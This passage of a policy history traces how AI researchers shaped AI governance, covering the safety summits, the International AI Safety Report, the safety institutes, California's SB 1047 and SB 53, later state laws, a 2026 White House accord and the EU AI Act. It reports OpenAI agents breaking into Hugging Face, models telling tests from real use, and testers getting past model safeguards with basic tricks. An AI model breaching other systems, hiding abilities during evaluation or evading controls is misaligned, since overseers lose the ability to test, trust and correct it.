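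In *Visions, Values, Voices*, O'Donovan and colleagues (2025) surveyed more than 4,000 AI researchers on a wider range of subjects. They found that 54% thought the benefits of AI outweighed the risks, compared with 13% of the British public. This is consistent with the AI Impacts findings, since a person can expect AI to do more good than harm and still think that a 5% chance of catastrophe deserves a great deal of work. But the result does suggest that the most worried signatories are not typical of their profession in their general attitude to AI.

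Researchers may also disagree because they have not encountered the same arguments. Field (2025), in *Why Do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 AI experts. Of these, 78% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but only 21% had heard of "instrumental convergence", the usual name for the argument about resources and off-switches that Omohundro presented in Memphis 17 years earlier. The sample is small, but it shows that we can infer little from a researcher's silence about a particular danger.

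Support for a pause depends heavily on the conditions attached to it. *Coordinated Pausing* cites a survey of 51 experts in which 93% thought companies should stop developing a system if they found sufficiently dangerous capabilities in it. The survey's organisers had picked the experts, many of whom worked on AI safety or policy, and people could disagree about what counts as "sufficiently dangerous". The March 2023 letter had asked companies to stop before anyone had found such a capability. By July 2026 OpenAI's models had broken into another company, and even then most signatories of *Pacing the Frontier* asked only for the means to slow down later.

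## What did governments outside the EU do with the researchers' concerns?

Between 2023 and 2026, governments held four international summits on AI, three of them outside the EU. They also commissioned a scientific report on AI's risks and set up institutes to test the most capable models. None of these measures placed a legal duty on any company. In the United States, binding safety rules for those models have come mainly from individual states, starting with a California law in force since January 2026. President Trump's administration has tried several times to override such laws, but so far Congress has not passed a statute to do so.

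### The summits

Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, invited governments, companies and researchers to a summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. The EU and 28 countries, including the United States and China, agreed on the Bletchley Declaration. They listed "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent" among the dangers of the most capable models (quoted in Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024, *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes*). A few years earlier, "alignment" in this sense had been a workshop term, used at events such as SafeML. The wording is good evidence that the field's ideas had reached the officials who drafted the declaration, though it does not show who brought them.

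Bengio, Russell and LeCun attended the summit. The week before, Bengio, Hinton, Russell and about 20 co-authors had published a short paper asking companies to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety. Participants in the first of the International Dialogues on AI Safety made the same request that autumn. The governments did not adopt that figure. They promised to identify risks together and base their policies on them, and several leading companies agreed in principle to let governments test new models before release. More than 100 unions, charities and other critics complained in an open letter that the summit had marginalised the workers and communities AI was already affecting. Gebru and her colleagues had made much the same objection to the pause letter.

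At the Seoul summit in May 2024, the British and South Korean hosts made innovation and inclusivity equal priorities with safety. Sixteen companies, including Zhipu AI of China, made the most specific promise. Each would publish a safety framework defining the risks it considered intolerable, and would not develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risks below that level. On paper, this was a conditional version of the pause that companies had ignored a year earlier. But each company set its own thresholds and judged for itself whether it had crossed them, and several had not published a framework by the deadline, the next summit.

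France named its February 2025 summit the AI Action Summit. About 60 countries signed a statement in which "safe" was one of seven adjectives describing the AI they wanted. The American vice-president, JD Vance, told delegates, "I'm not here this morning to talk about AI safety". The United States and Britain refused to sign. Britain wanted more on national security and on how governments would manage AI in practice. Amodei called the summit a missed opportunity. Researchers had given the governments a full scientific assessment of the risks less than two weeks earlier, so a lack of expert advice does not explain the result.

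India held the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February 2026, and this time the United States endorsed the declaration. MeriTalk contrasted the declaration with Bletchley's focus on safety, noting that the governments now stressed security, "industry-led voluntary measures" and policies that enable innovation, a framing close to the Trump administration's. More countries signed as the subject broadened from frontier risks to the benefits of AI, and the broader subject may be part of the reason. Switzerland will host the next summit in Geneva in 2027.

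### The International AI Safety Report

At Bletchley the British government commissioned a report on the state of the science and asked Bengio to chair it. He and his colleagues published an interim version just before the Seoul summit, the first full edition in January 2025 and a second in February 2026.

Bengio leads a team of independent writers, most of them academics, and a larger group of senior advisers reviews their drafts. Governments take part through an expert advisory panel. For the first edition, 30 countries, the EU, the United Nations and the OECD (a group of mostly rich countries) each nominated a representative to comment. The writers must consider the comments but have the final say over the text. Governments have more power over the UN's climate panel, whose summary for policymakers they approve line by line. Bengio's arrangement lets the scientists write more freely, but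 it also means that a government can nominate a panel member without endorsing the report's findings.

Several people from earlier stages of this history were senior advisers to the first edition. They included Dietterich, who had sat on the AAAI panel; Felten, who had organised the White House workshops of 2016; McDermid, who had spoken at AISafety; and Russell, Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang, three of the four conveners of the International Dialogues. Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist who is sceptical of forecasts of catastrophe, was also a senior adviser. Through the report, people who had worked on these questions for years could now advise governments. Because the group also included sceptics, its agreement on a point carries more weight than agreement among the signatories of a letter.

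In the 2026 edition, more than 100 experts concluded that general-purpose AI had continued to improve, particularly in mathematics, programming and tasks it carries out by itself. Leading systems had reached gold-medal standard on International Mathematical Olympiad problems but still failed at some apparently simpler tasks. Several developers had added safeguards to new models in 2025 because they could not rule out that the models would help a novice make a biological weapon. Some models could also tell a test from real use, so a dangerous ability might not show up until after release.

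Bengio and his colleagues found early signs of behaviour relevant to loss of control, but judged that existing systems were not capable enough to escape human control. They noted that experts disagree widely about how likely future systems are to do so. Five months after they finished the report, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. The breach is a far more serious example of this behaviour, but it doesn't overturn the judgement about capability, since people did stop the agents.

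The International AI Safety Report does not recommend policies, so a government can accept all its findings and still do nothing. It describes an "evidence dilemma" in which officials who act before the evidence is clear may choose useless measures, while those who wait may act too late. In February 2026 Bengio confirmed that the United States, which had backed the first edition, had not backed the second. Even so, the report has a chair, a secretariat in the British government and a publication schedule, and it has continued even though the summits it was written for have dropped the word "safety" from their titles.

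### The safety institutes

Britain and the United States announced AI safety institutes at the time of the Bletchley summit, and Japan set one up in February 2024. Araujo and colleagues call these the first wave. The British institute grew out of a taskforce that the government had announced in April 2023, before the extinction statement. The statement therefore can't have caused the government to create the taskforce, though it may have affected what the taskforce did next.

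The institutes mainly evaluate models, which means testing what they can do and what they are likely to do. The British institute's staff have asked models expert-level questions about chemistry and biology, set them hacking exercises, and tried to get round their safeguards. In May 2024 they reported that basic tricks worked on every model whose safeguards they had tested. Later that year the British and American institutes jointly tested new models from Anthropic and OpenAI before release.

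The American and British governments both hired people who had helped create the field. Paul Christiano, who had won one of the 2015 grants and co-written *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, became head of AI safety at the American institute. In Britain, David Krueger, whose work on systems that manipulate their users had appeared at SafeML, advised the original taskforce. Geoffrey Irving, who had studied scalable oversight at OpenAI and DeepMind, became the British institute's chief scientist. These jobs are stronger evidence of influence than a seat on an advisory panel, because these researchers decided what the government would test.

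By October 2024, the British institute had about £100 million in funding and dozens of researchers, according to Araujo and colleagues, while the American one had $10 million and around a dozen people.

The first-wave institutes have no regulatory powers. They cannot demand access to a model, delay a release or fine a company, so they depend on the cooperation of the companies they assess. Araujo and colleagues report a concern that this close relationship could affect the institutes' impartiality. Other critics thought the institutes duplicated the work of standards bodies, or neglected fairness and bias by concentrating on one kind of risk.

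In February 2025 the British government narrowed the job of its AI Safety Institute, renaming it the AI Security Institute and saying it would not work on bias or freedom of speech. That June the US AI Safety Institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said people had used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation. Both bodies kept testing for cyber and biological dangers, so researchers worried about catastrophe lost less than one might expect from the new names. Researchers who wanted the same bodies to look at discrimination lost more.

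### The fight over SB 1047

Joe Biden signed an executive order in October 2023 that required developers of the most powerful models to give the federal government their safety test results. Donald Trump revoked it on his first day back in office in January 2025. By then the main argument about binding rules had moved to California, where many of the leading AI companies are based.

Scott Wiener, a state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. The political arm of the Center for AI Safety, which had published the extinction statement, co-sponsored the bill. The bill covered models trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations at a cost of more than $100 million. At the time, no released model was known to have used that much computing power.

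Under the bill, a developer of such a model would have had to write a safety plan before training it and be able to shut down every copy under its control. Researchers had been writing about shutdown since the Memphis workshop of 2008. The developer could not have released a model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", meaning mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from causes such as weapons, attacks on infrastructure or crimes the model committed with little human oversight. Developers would also have needed an outside audit every year from 2026, and the state attorney general could have sued those that broke the rules.

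Hinton, Bengio and Russell, with the law professor Lawrence Lessig, wrote a letter supporting California's AI safety bill, SB 1047, in August 2024. They called the bill the "bare minimum" for effective regulation and said that sandwich shops faced more rules than AI systems that could cause a catastrophe. They mainly argued that the companies had already promised to do most of this testing voluntarily, so a law would add little work for developers who kept their promises and would stop the others from skipping tests.

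Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, whose ImageNet data set had helped start the deep-learning boom, opposed the bill. She thought developers would stop publishing models openly if they could be held responsible for what other people did with them. She expected this to hurt universities and small companies most, since they can't afford to build their own models. Andrew Ng argued that lawmakers should regulate uses, not the technology. An electric motor can go into a blender or a guided bomb, he said, and nobody expects the motor's maker to guarantee that it will never do harm. LeCun thought the bill would badly damage research and was based on fears of a danger that did not exist.

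Ng's comparison is the most important of these objections, because if he is right, almost any law about models is a mistake. It works well for a model that does only what its user asks, but less well for a system that can plan and act by itself and might try to escape control, which a motor cannot do. Also, only the developer can test a model before anyone else has it. But in 2024 the supporters had few real examples of such behaviour, and their opponents could reasonably call it speculation.

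Wiener changed the bill to meet at least part of Li's objection. The amended shutdown rule did not cover copies that had left the developer's control, and anyone who spent more than $10 million modifying a model would become responsible for the new version. The developer of an open model would still have had to consider what people might do after removing its safeguards. Some models might have been too dangerous for any precaution to be enough, and the law could then have prevented their open release. Supporters regarded this as the purpose of the bill, so further amendments could not have removed the disagreement.

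Each side could also point to the other's interests. LeCun worked for Meta, which opposed the bill, Li had recently founded an AI company and Ng ran an investment fund. The director of the Center for AI Safety had co-founded a company that sold safety testing, and gave up his stake during the debate. These interests help to explain why legislators could not simply defer to the experts, though they do not make anyone's argument wrong. Belfield had expected researchers to have most influence when they were more united than their competitors. On this bill they were divided, and the disagreement extended to Hinton, Bengio and LeCun, who had shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour.

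The legislature passed the bill anyway, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. He considered it too narrow because it covered only the largest and most expensive models, although smaller, specialised ones might prove equally dangerous. He said this could give the public a false sense of security. He also considered it too broad because it applied the same strict standards to basic functions as to decisions in high-risk settings.

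### How SB 53 grew out of the veto

On the day of the veto, Newsom announced that Li and other experts would help the state develop rules based on evidence. Li, Jennifer Tour Chayes of Berkeley and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former California Supreme Court justice, led the group, which published its final report in June 2025. They recommended that developers disclose more about their safety practices, that the state protect whistleblowers and collect incident reports, and that outside experts have more freedom to test models. They also warned against using computing power as the only threshold. In their view, the evidence that models could contribute to biological weapons or loss of control had grown since their March 2025 draft.

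Wiener had introduced a new bill, SB 53, early that year. At first it dealt mainly with whistleblowers and a public computing cluster. In July, three weeks after the experts' report, he added the duties to publish safety frameworks and report incidents, and said he had drawn on the group's recommendations. The change and his explanation of it are some of the clearest evidence of expert influence in this history. Newsom signed the bill on 29 September 2025.

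| | SB 1047 (vetoed in 2024) | SB 53 (in force since January 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Developers covered | Over 10^26 operations and $100 million in training costs | Over 10^26 operations; most duties also require over $500 million in annual revenue |
| Safety plan | Write, follow and publish it, with redactions | Write, follow and publish it, with redactions |
| Unreasonable risk | No release | No rule |
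| Shutdown | Developer must be able to shut down its own copies | No rule |
| Outside audit | Every year from 2026 | No rule |
| Reporting incidents | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger |
| Whistleblowers | Protected | Protected |

SB 53 kept the earlier bill's requirements that companies disclose information, but not the provisions that would have made them stop. Newsom also accepted the threshold of 10^26 operations that he had criticised a year earlier, which suggests he had objected more to the duties attached to it than to the threshold itself. A company can comply with SB 53 by publishing a weak plan and following it, although the public, its own staff and its insurers can see that the plan is weak. The state can fine a company up to $1 million for each violation, a small sum for one with $500 million in revenue.

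SB 53 also put "loss of control" into American law. Developers must report it to the state's emergency office, but only if it causes death or injury. OpenAI's agents injured nobody at Hugging Face, so the breach probably did not meet that part of the definition. A separate clause, which might be easier to apply, covers a model that deceives its developer to subvert controls in a way that clearly raises the risk of catastrophe.

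### Later state laws

New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. The version the legislature passed would have banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Hochul negotiated changes that removed the ban and brought the law close to SB 53, with the same thresholds for computing power and revenue. New York kept a shorter deadline of 72 hours for reporting incidents and created an office to oversee developers.

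Illinois restored the audit requirement that California had dropped. Its law, SB 315, requires large developers of frontier models to have an independent audit every year from 2028. Audits address the main weakness of California's SB 53, because a published plan is little evidence that anyone follows it. But auditors must understand frontier models and not depend on the goodwill of the companies that pay them, and few people meet both requirements.

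California addressed that shortage in September 2026 with SB 813 and AB 1405. According to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026), these laws create a process for validating AI auditors but do not by themselves require any developer to hire one. In 2019, Jack Clark and Gillian Hadfield had proposed licensing private regulators and requiring developers to buy their services. California has so far adopted something like the first half of that proposal.

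State officials have also used their general powers. In August 2026 Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, opened a formal investigation into the Hugging Face breach, and at the end of September he served a subpoena (California Attorney General's Office, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). In November he sued OpenAI, alleging that it misled and endangered the public by knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring (California Attorney General's Office, *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West*, 2026). No court has yet ruled on the claim.

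### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, two years to the day after Newsom's veto, Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which by then owned xAI. Each promised to set up four layers of protection:

- internal controls that monitor models during training and use, and prevent them from hacking or gaining unintended access to other systems;
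- an internal team to check that the controls work and fix any problems;
- an independent external auditor;
- an independent committee of the board to oversee the other two groups.

In some ways this is stricter than SB 53, which requires neither an auditor nor a board committee. The first promise also matches what went wrong in July closely enough to suggest that the summer's breaches shaped the text. But nobody can enforce the promises. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) records that Trump called them "morally binding". The signatories said only that it might make sense "over time" to turn the steps into law.

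The promises could still have some legal effect. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer-protection law, can act against companies that deceive the public, and it was already investigating several AI developers. A company that publicly promised an independent audit and never arranged one would risk FTC action. The signatories also take a risk by keeping their promise to meet regularly to establish standards. Crowell & Moring note that plaintiffs have already sued AI companies under competition law for allegedly coordinating to "pace" development.

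Officials met the companies again on 3 December to set dates. According to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, the companies agreed to form an internal team and hire an external auditor by the end of 2026, and to have minimum standards for internal controls by the end of January 2027. They will only "aim" to have a board committee meet by then. The dates make it possible to check whether the companies have kept their promises, which the accord as signed did not.

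| | State laws | White House accord |
|---|---|---|
| Who decided the terms | Legislators and governors | The president and six companies |
| Who must comply | Every developer above the threshold | The companies that signed |
| Published safety plan | Required in California and New York | Not among the four layers |
| Outside audit | Required in Illinois from 2028 | Promised by the end of 2026 |
| If a company does not comply | Fines | No penalty in the accord |

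### Who may regulate: Congress, the president or the states

The accord did not stop the administration's longer campaign against state AI laws. Its allies in Congress had first tried to pass a ten-year ban on such laws, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 in July 2025 to remove it from a budget bill, as Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) recounts. In December 2025 Trump signed Executive Order 14365. It directed the attorney general to set up a task force solely to challenge state AI laws, and it made states with "onerous" laws ineligible for some federal broadband money.

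An executive order can't repeal a state statute, so its effect depends on how courts rule and how much states fear losing money. Political pressure worked faster in Utah, where the White House wrote to the leader of the state Senate in February 2026 to oppose HB 286, which it called "unfixable". The bill, by the Republican Doug Fiefia, would have required safety plans, incident reports and whistleblower protections. It cleared a House committee without dissent but died in the Senate (Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026)). Fiefia has since won a seat in that Senate and plans to bring the bill back.

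Companies have a fair argument for a single national law. Matt Schruers, who runs a technology trade association, told a panel in December that conflicting state rules are especially expensive for small businesses (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). The argument is weaker for frontier safety, where the state laws mostly apply to companies with over $500 million in revenue and use similar definitions. It also depends on Congress passing something to replace the state laws. Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, argued on the same panel that a federal law should match the strongest state protections.

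Congress's most serious attempt at a law is the FRONTIER Act, which Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced in July 2026. Their earlier draft would have blocked state laws for three years, and a safety group complained that it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI (Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026)). The July version would stop states from placing new duties on developers only in the areas where the bill sets its own rules, which are risk transparency, audits and incident reporting. SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 cover the same areas.

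The US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) contains much of what safety researchers had asked for. It uses the same threshold of 10^26 operations. Large developers would publish a safety framework and pay for an annual audit by a firm in which they have no financial interest. The largest, with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years, would also face assessment by organisations that the Commerce Department licenses. This is nearly all of Clark and Hadfield's idea, though the drafters may not have taken it from them.

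The bill would make loss of control a reportable incident even if nobody was hurt, which would close the gap in California's definition. But it doesn't define loss of control, so a company could argue that a contained breach such as Hugging Face's did not qualify. Two other details favour developers. Assessors would judge whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risks, although there is no agreed method for comparing them. Officials could raise the computing threshold but not lower it, which would be a problem if Newsom was right that smaller models may become dangerous.

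In the November elections the Democrats won both houses of Congress, and Trahan began rewriting the bill before they took over. On 19 November she proposed "floor preemption", under which the federal law would override only weaker state laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). Three days later the National Governors Association, which represents governors of both parties, asked Congress for a national framework that left states their authority to protect consumers, workers and children. PYMNTS's *Governors Urge Congress to Preserve State Authority in National AI Framework* reports that the association thought Washington should oversee national and international risks. Loss of control would presumably be one of those, so the governors' position offers less protection to SB 53 than to state laws on chatbots and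 children.

The administration has meanwhile set up new bodies. Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force on 4 October and gave it 120 days to report on the risks and opportunities of AI. At its first meeting it reportedly asked the president's council of science advisers to study three subjects, including "model control and accountability" (RedState's *Trump’s 'Super Intelligence Force' Has a Huge Challenge* (2026)). In November the Justice Department announced its own task force. It will take over the work of the group that Trump's order had created to challenge state laws. National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* says its purpose is to coordinate enforcement, protect American technology from misuse and support innovation.

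By early December 2026, no federal statute had overridden a state AI law or required developers to guard against losing control of a model. Trahan may go ahead without Obernolte, who had not agreed to her changes. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a report that her new version would add disclosure and audit rules for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build their successors with little human involvement.

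## How did AI researchers influence the text of the EU AI Act?

AI researchers influenced the AI Act most clearly through an expert group that the European Commission appointed in 2018. The Commission turned much of the group's advice into rules for high-risk uses of AI. It left general-purpose models out of its 2021 proposal, and researchers and campaigners objected. Governments began drafting clauses about these models a year before OpenAI released ChatGPT, but alarm over ChatGPT and company lobbying against stricter rules did much to shape the final ones.

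### The High-Level Expert Group

The High-Level Expert Group on AI's job was to write ethics guidelines and recommend policies and investments. The Commission chose its 52 members through an open call. *A survey of the European Union's artificial intelligence ecosystem* (2021) counts 23 from industry, 19 from academia and 10 from civil society, but these categories don't show how many were AI researchers. The academics included philosophers and lawyers, while some industry members did research, such as Francesca Rossi of IBM and Urs Bergmann, who developed algorithms for the online retailer Zalando. AI researchers were almost certainly a minority. Jaan Tallinn, a founder of the Future of Life Institute, was also a member, so at least two people from the Puerto Rico conference now formally advised the Commission.

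The group asked Bergmann and Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher at the University of Mainz, to define "red lines", meaning things nobody in Europe should do with AI. They held workshops and proposed examples such as research on autonomous weapons, the scoring of citizens, automatic identification by facial recognition, and AI systems that hide the fact that they are machines. Klöver and Fanta report in *No red lines* that industry members then pressed the group to remove the term from the whole document. The April 2019 guidelines discussed "concerns" and "tensions" instead. Another member, Ursula Pachl of the European consumer organisation BEUC, said the term's leading opponent was the head of Digitaleurope, a technology lobby group, who declined to comment.

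Metzinger and Pachl's account is one-sided because they had lost the argument, but they were right that neither "red lines" nor "non-negotiable" appears in the final version. Metzinger (2019) had already complained, in slides for a European Parliament panel in March of that year, that industry dominated the guidelines. In an essay excerpted in the Business and Human Rights Resource Centre's *"Ethics washing" made in Europe*, he called them a compromise he was not proud of but still the best in the world, and said the United States and China had nothing comparable.

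The risk of losing control of AI nearly disappeared from the guidelines, this time because of other academics. Metzinger and some colleagues had drafted a section on long-term risks, including the risk that AI systems might become intelligent enough to act independently. He considered this very unlikely but thought the group should not ignore it. According to Klöver and Fanta, the AI researcher Virginia Dignum and the philosopher Luciano Floridi threatened to withdraw if the section stayed. The group reduced it to a footnote, which recorded that some members took such risks seriously and "many others consider this unrealistic". In *The European Commission's Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, Häggström (2019) says he worked with Metzinger on text that was left out of the guidelines and shared Metzinger's disappointment.

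Two months later, the group brought back the term "red lines" in its policy recommendations, with examples of uses it wanted governments to prohibit. *Artificial Intelligence Governance and Ethics* (2019) noted that this answered some of the criticism, but doubted whether the EU would act on the recommendations.

### From guidelines to a draft law

Belfield records that by early 2020 Margrethe Vestager, the commissioner responsible for digital policy, had strongly indicated that future regulation would build on the group's work. The Commission's White Paper, published in February 2020, endorsed the seven requirements in the group's guidelines, including human oversight, technical robustness and accountability, and proposed making several of them compulsory for high-risk uses.

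Metzinger and Mark Coeckelbergh, another philosopher in the group, wrote an essay in Tagesspiegel Background, *Europe needs more guts when it comes to AI ethics*, accusing the Commission of failing to listen to its own experts. According to Peschl's summary, they welcomed the emphasis on trustworthiness but found the ethical dimension almost absent. They were probably too pessimistic, because the Commission was turning the group's ethical language into legal requirements such as record-keeping, which can look much less like ethics than a statement about human dignity.

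The Commission presented its proposal for the AI Act on 21 April 2021. It said in the accompanying memorandum that it had derived the minimum requirements for high-risk systems from the group's guidelines, which more than 350 organisations had tried out. The draft articles on data, documentation, human oversight, accuracy and security cover many of the same subjects. Together, the acknowledgement and the similar text are very good evidence that the group influenced the proposal. But industry held about half the group's seats, so the credit does not belong to AI researchers alone.

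Some of the red lines also reappeared in the proposed law. It banned public authorities from scoring citizens' social behaviour and restricted police use of live face recognition in public places, with exceptions. It also gave people a right to know when they were dealing with a machine. The proposal left out autonomous weapons because the Act does not apply to military systems. Digital-rights groups had campaigned against face recognition too, so it is harder to credit the expert group with the bans than with the requirements.

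### Why general-purpose models did not fit

*Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2021) describes a draft law that combined prohibitions with checks borrowed from EU product-safety law. Manufacturers of lifts or toys must show that a product meets certain requirements before they sell it. The Commission wanted similar rules for AI systems, with requirements based on each system's purpose.

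A provider would first state the system's intended purpose. If that purpose was on a list of high-risk uses, such as sorting job applications or assessing loan applicants, the provider would have to meet the requirements and assess the system before putting it on the market. Providers of chatbots and some other systems would only have to disclose what the systems were. For most AI, providers would have no new duties.

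A general-purpose model has no single purpose to classify, since the same language model could help a child with homework or help a recruiter reject applicants. In *General Purpose AI systems in the AI Act*, Boine and Rolnick (2023) compared the problem to fitting a square peg into a round hole. Under the 2021 proposal, a company that turned a model into a recruitment tool would be responsible for the whole product, including parts it had not built and could not inspect. The Commission knew that such companies would need help from their suppliers, but left the companies to arrange it by contract.

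### The case for closing the gap

The Future of Life Institute published its first position paper on the Act, *FLI Position Paper on the EU AI Act*, in August 2021. According to a literature note on the paper, it mainly recommended taking account of AI's full and future risks, strengthening the protection of fundamental rights, and supporting innovation. The institute's example of a neglected risk was GPT-3, an OpenAI language model that often associated Muslims with shooting and bombs.

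Researchers in Cambridge responded to the Commission's consultation in the same month with *Submission of Feedback to the European Commission's Proposal for a Regulation* (Clarke, Whittlestone and colleagues, 2021), which welcomed the proposal. Its six authors included Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and José Hernández-Orallo, who had both helped found the SafeAI workshop, and Belfield, who had published an analysis of activism by AI researchers a year earlier. The submission was one of hundreds the Commission received.

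The Future of Life Institute's *Recommendations for a Future-Proof AI Act* (2022), published in March, put general-purpose systems first. In May the institute devoted a whole paper to them, *General Purpose AI and the AI Act* (2022). It notes that companies were building hundreds of products on a few models, so a fault in one model could affect every product built on it. It argues that the firms building the products, many of them small and European, could not understand the full scope of the risks in a model that an American company had trained. The developer could test the model better, and one assessment by the developer would save work for everyone else. The paper also argues that legislators could not wait for problems to appear, because companies could apply these models to new fields much faster than the EU could pass laws.

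The Future of Life Institute took part of this argument from ALLAI, a Dutch organisation that promotes responsible AI. ALLAI had warned that leaving the developers out would put the whole burden on their customers, who might find it technically impossible to comply. Dignum, one of ALLAI's founders, had objected to the passage on long-term risks in 2019, but ALLAI and the institute could agree on who should test a language model without her changing her mind about superintelligence.

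The institute's paper cited extremist text, prejudice, leaks of personal data, and a chatbot built on GPT-3 that told a person to commit suicide. It did not mention loss of control or human extinction. It also noted that GPT-3 had learned to write simple programs, which its developers had not expected. That example could support a worry about future systems, but a legislator could accept the institute's proposals without sharing that worry. Similarly, researchers could sign the 2015 open letter on research priorities without sharing it.

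### What companies and open-source developers answered

Microsoft told the Commission at a meeting in March 2023 that regulation should focus on "the risk of the applications and not on the technology", and OpenAI had argued the same shortly before it released ChatGPT. The campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory obtained the minutes of the Microsoft meeting through freedom-of-information requests for *Byte by byte* (2023).

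Andrew Ng later used this argument against California's SB 1047, and it has some force. A company that sells a recruitment tool knows who will use it and what could go wrong, while the developer of the underlying model can only guess. But the recruitment company cannot remove a bias the model learned in training if it has no access to the training data. Both companies control part of the risk, so it makes sense to give each one duties suited to what it can do.

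Open-source developers had a different objection. LAION, a German non-profit that publishes data sets and models, feared that rules written for large companies would prevent researchers from releasing models openly. A developer who puts a model on the internet has no customers in the ordinary sense and cannot monitor how people use it. The Future of Life Institute's proposal would have required all providers of general-purpose systems to keep looking for new risks and to undergo an outside assessment. A large technology company could afford this, but a university group might reasonably decide not to publish at all.

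### How the clauses changed

The Commission proposes EU laws. The Parliament, which voters elect directly, and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, each adopt a position on the proposal. The two then negotiate a common text with the Commission's help.

General-purpose systems entered the draft in November 2021, when Slovenia, which then chaired the Council's meetings, added an Article 52a on them. The article mainly exempted them, because offering a general-purpose system would not by itself bring a developer under the Act. During 2022 the French and then the Czech chairs replaced the exemption with duties. The Council's position of December 2022 applied many of the high-risk requirements to general-purpose systems that customers might use for high-risk purposes. But it left the details for the Commission to decide later, and a developer could avoid the duties by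 ruling out all high-risk uses in good faith.

The Council's definition closely resembles the one that the Future of Life Institute proposed in May. Both describe systems that perform "generally applicable functions" and give nearly the same examples, from speech recognition to translation. The institute had borrowed the list of examples from the Council's earlier Slovenian draft, so the resemblance does not prove that the Council copied the institute. The change from exemption to duties is better evidence of the institute's influence, because it followed within months of the institute's March recommendations and went in the direction the institute wanted. However, several governments and parliamentary committees were also suggesting changes at the time, and ALLAI had made the main argument first.

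The Parliament adopted its position in June 2023. Most of the new duties in it concerned "foundation models", a term that researchers at Stanford University coined in 2021 for models that are trained on broad data and can be adapted to many tasks. The Parliament largely followed their definition. It wanted developers of all such models to show that they had reduced foreseeable risks to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment and democracy.

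| | Future of Life Institute's proposal, May 2022 | Council, December 2022 | Parliament, June 2023 | Final Act, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | All general-purpose systems | Systems that could serve high-risk uses, unless the provider rules these out | Foundation models, with more duties for generative ones | All general-purpose models, with more duties for those that pose systemic risk |
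| Main duties | Follow the high-risk rules as far as possible; assess foreseeable misuse | Follow the high-risk rules, in a form the Commission would decide | Reduce foreseeable risks; manage training data; document the model | Document the model and summarise its training data. For systemic risk: test it, reduce risks and report serious incidents |
| Outside assessors | Required before release | Not required | Suggested as one method | Not required |
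| Loss of control | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Models need appropriate "corrigibility" | Mentioned in a non-binding recital |

"Corrigibility", or not resisting correction, was a topic at AAAI's ethics workshop in 2015. The European Parliament later listed it in a draft of the AI Act, alongside predictability, interpretability and cybersecurity. The draft did not define the word, so a developer could have read it as no more than the ability to fix mistakes. There is no public record of who suggested it, and the duties in the final Act do not include it.

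### ChatGPT and the lobbying of 2023

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, six days before the Council adopted its position on the Act. By January, ChatGPT had an estimated 100 million monthly users. *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act* (Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter, 2024) says that its popularity surprised EU legislators and started a debate about whether such systems needed their own rules. In March, Brando Benifei and Dragoș Tudorache, who led the Parliament's work on the Act, proposed treating systems that write complex text without human oversight as high-risk. Axel Voss, a German conservative, objected that this would cover many activities that were not risky at all.

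Members of the Parliament reported 67 meetings on AI that month, the most in any month of the year up to mid-October. Corporate Europe Observatory counted 277 meetings over the whole period, 185 of them with companies and trade associations and about a tenth with civil society. OpenAI had seven meetings. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, recalled that OpenAI's staff showed her ChatGPT, assured her that they were doing all they could to make AI safe, and asked for "flexibility".

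The Commission's figures are even more lopsided. Its senior officials reported 97 meetings on AI in 2023, 84 with industry, 12 with civil society and one with academics or a research institute. Corporate Europe Observatory campaigns against corporate lobbying, but it took these numbers from the officials' own disclosures. The numbers are good evidence of access but weaker evidence of influence, because one persuasive meeting may matter more than ten others. They also miss researchers who spoke for a company or a campaign group.

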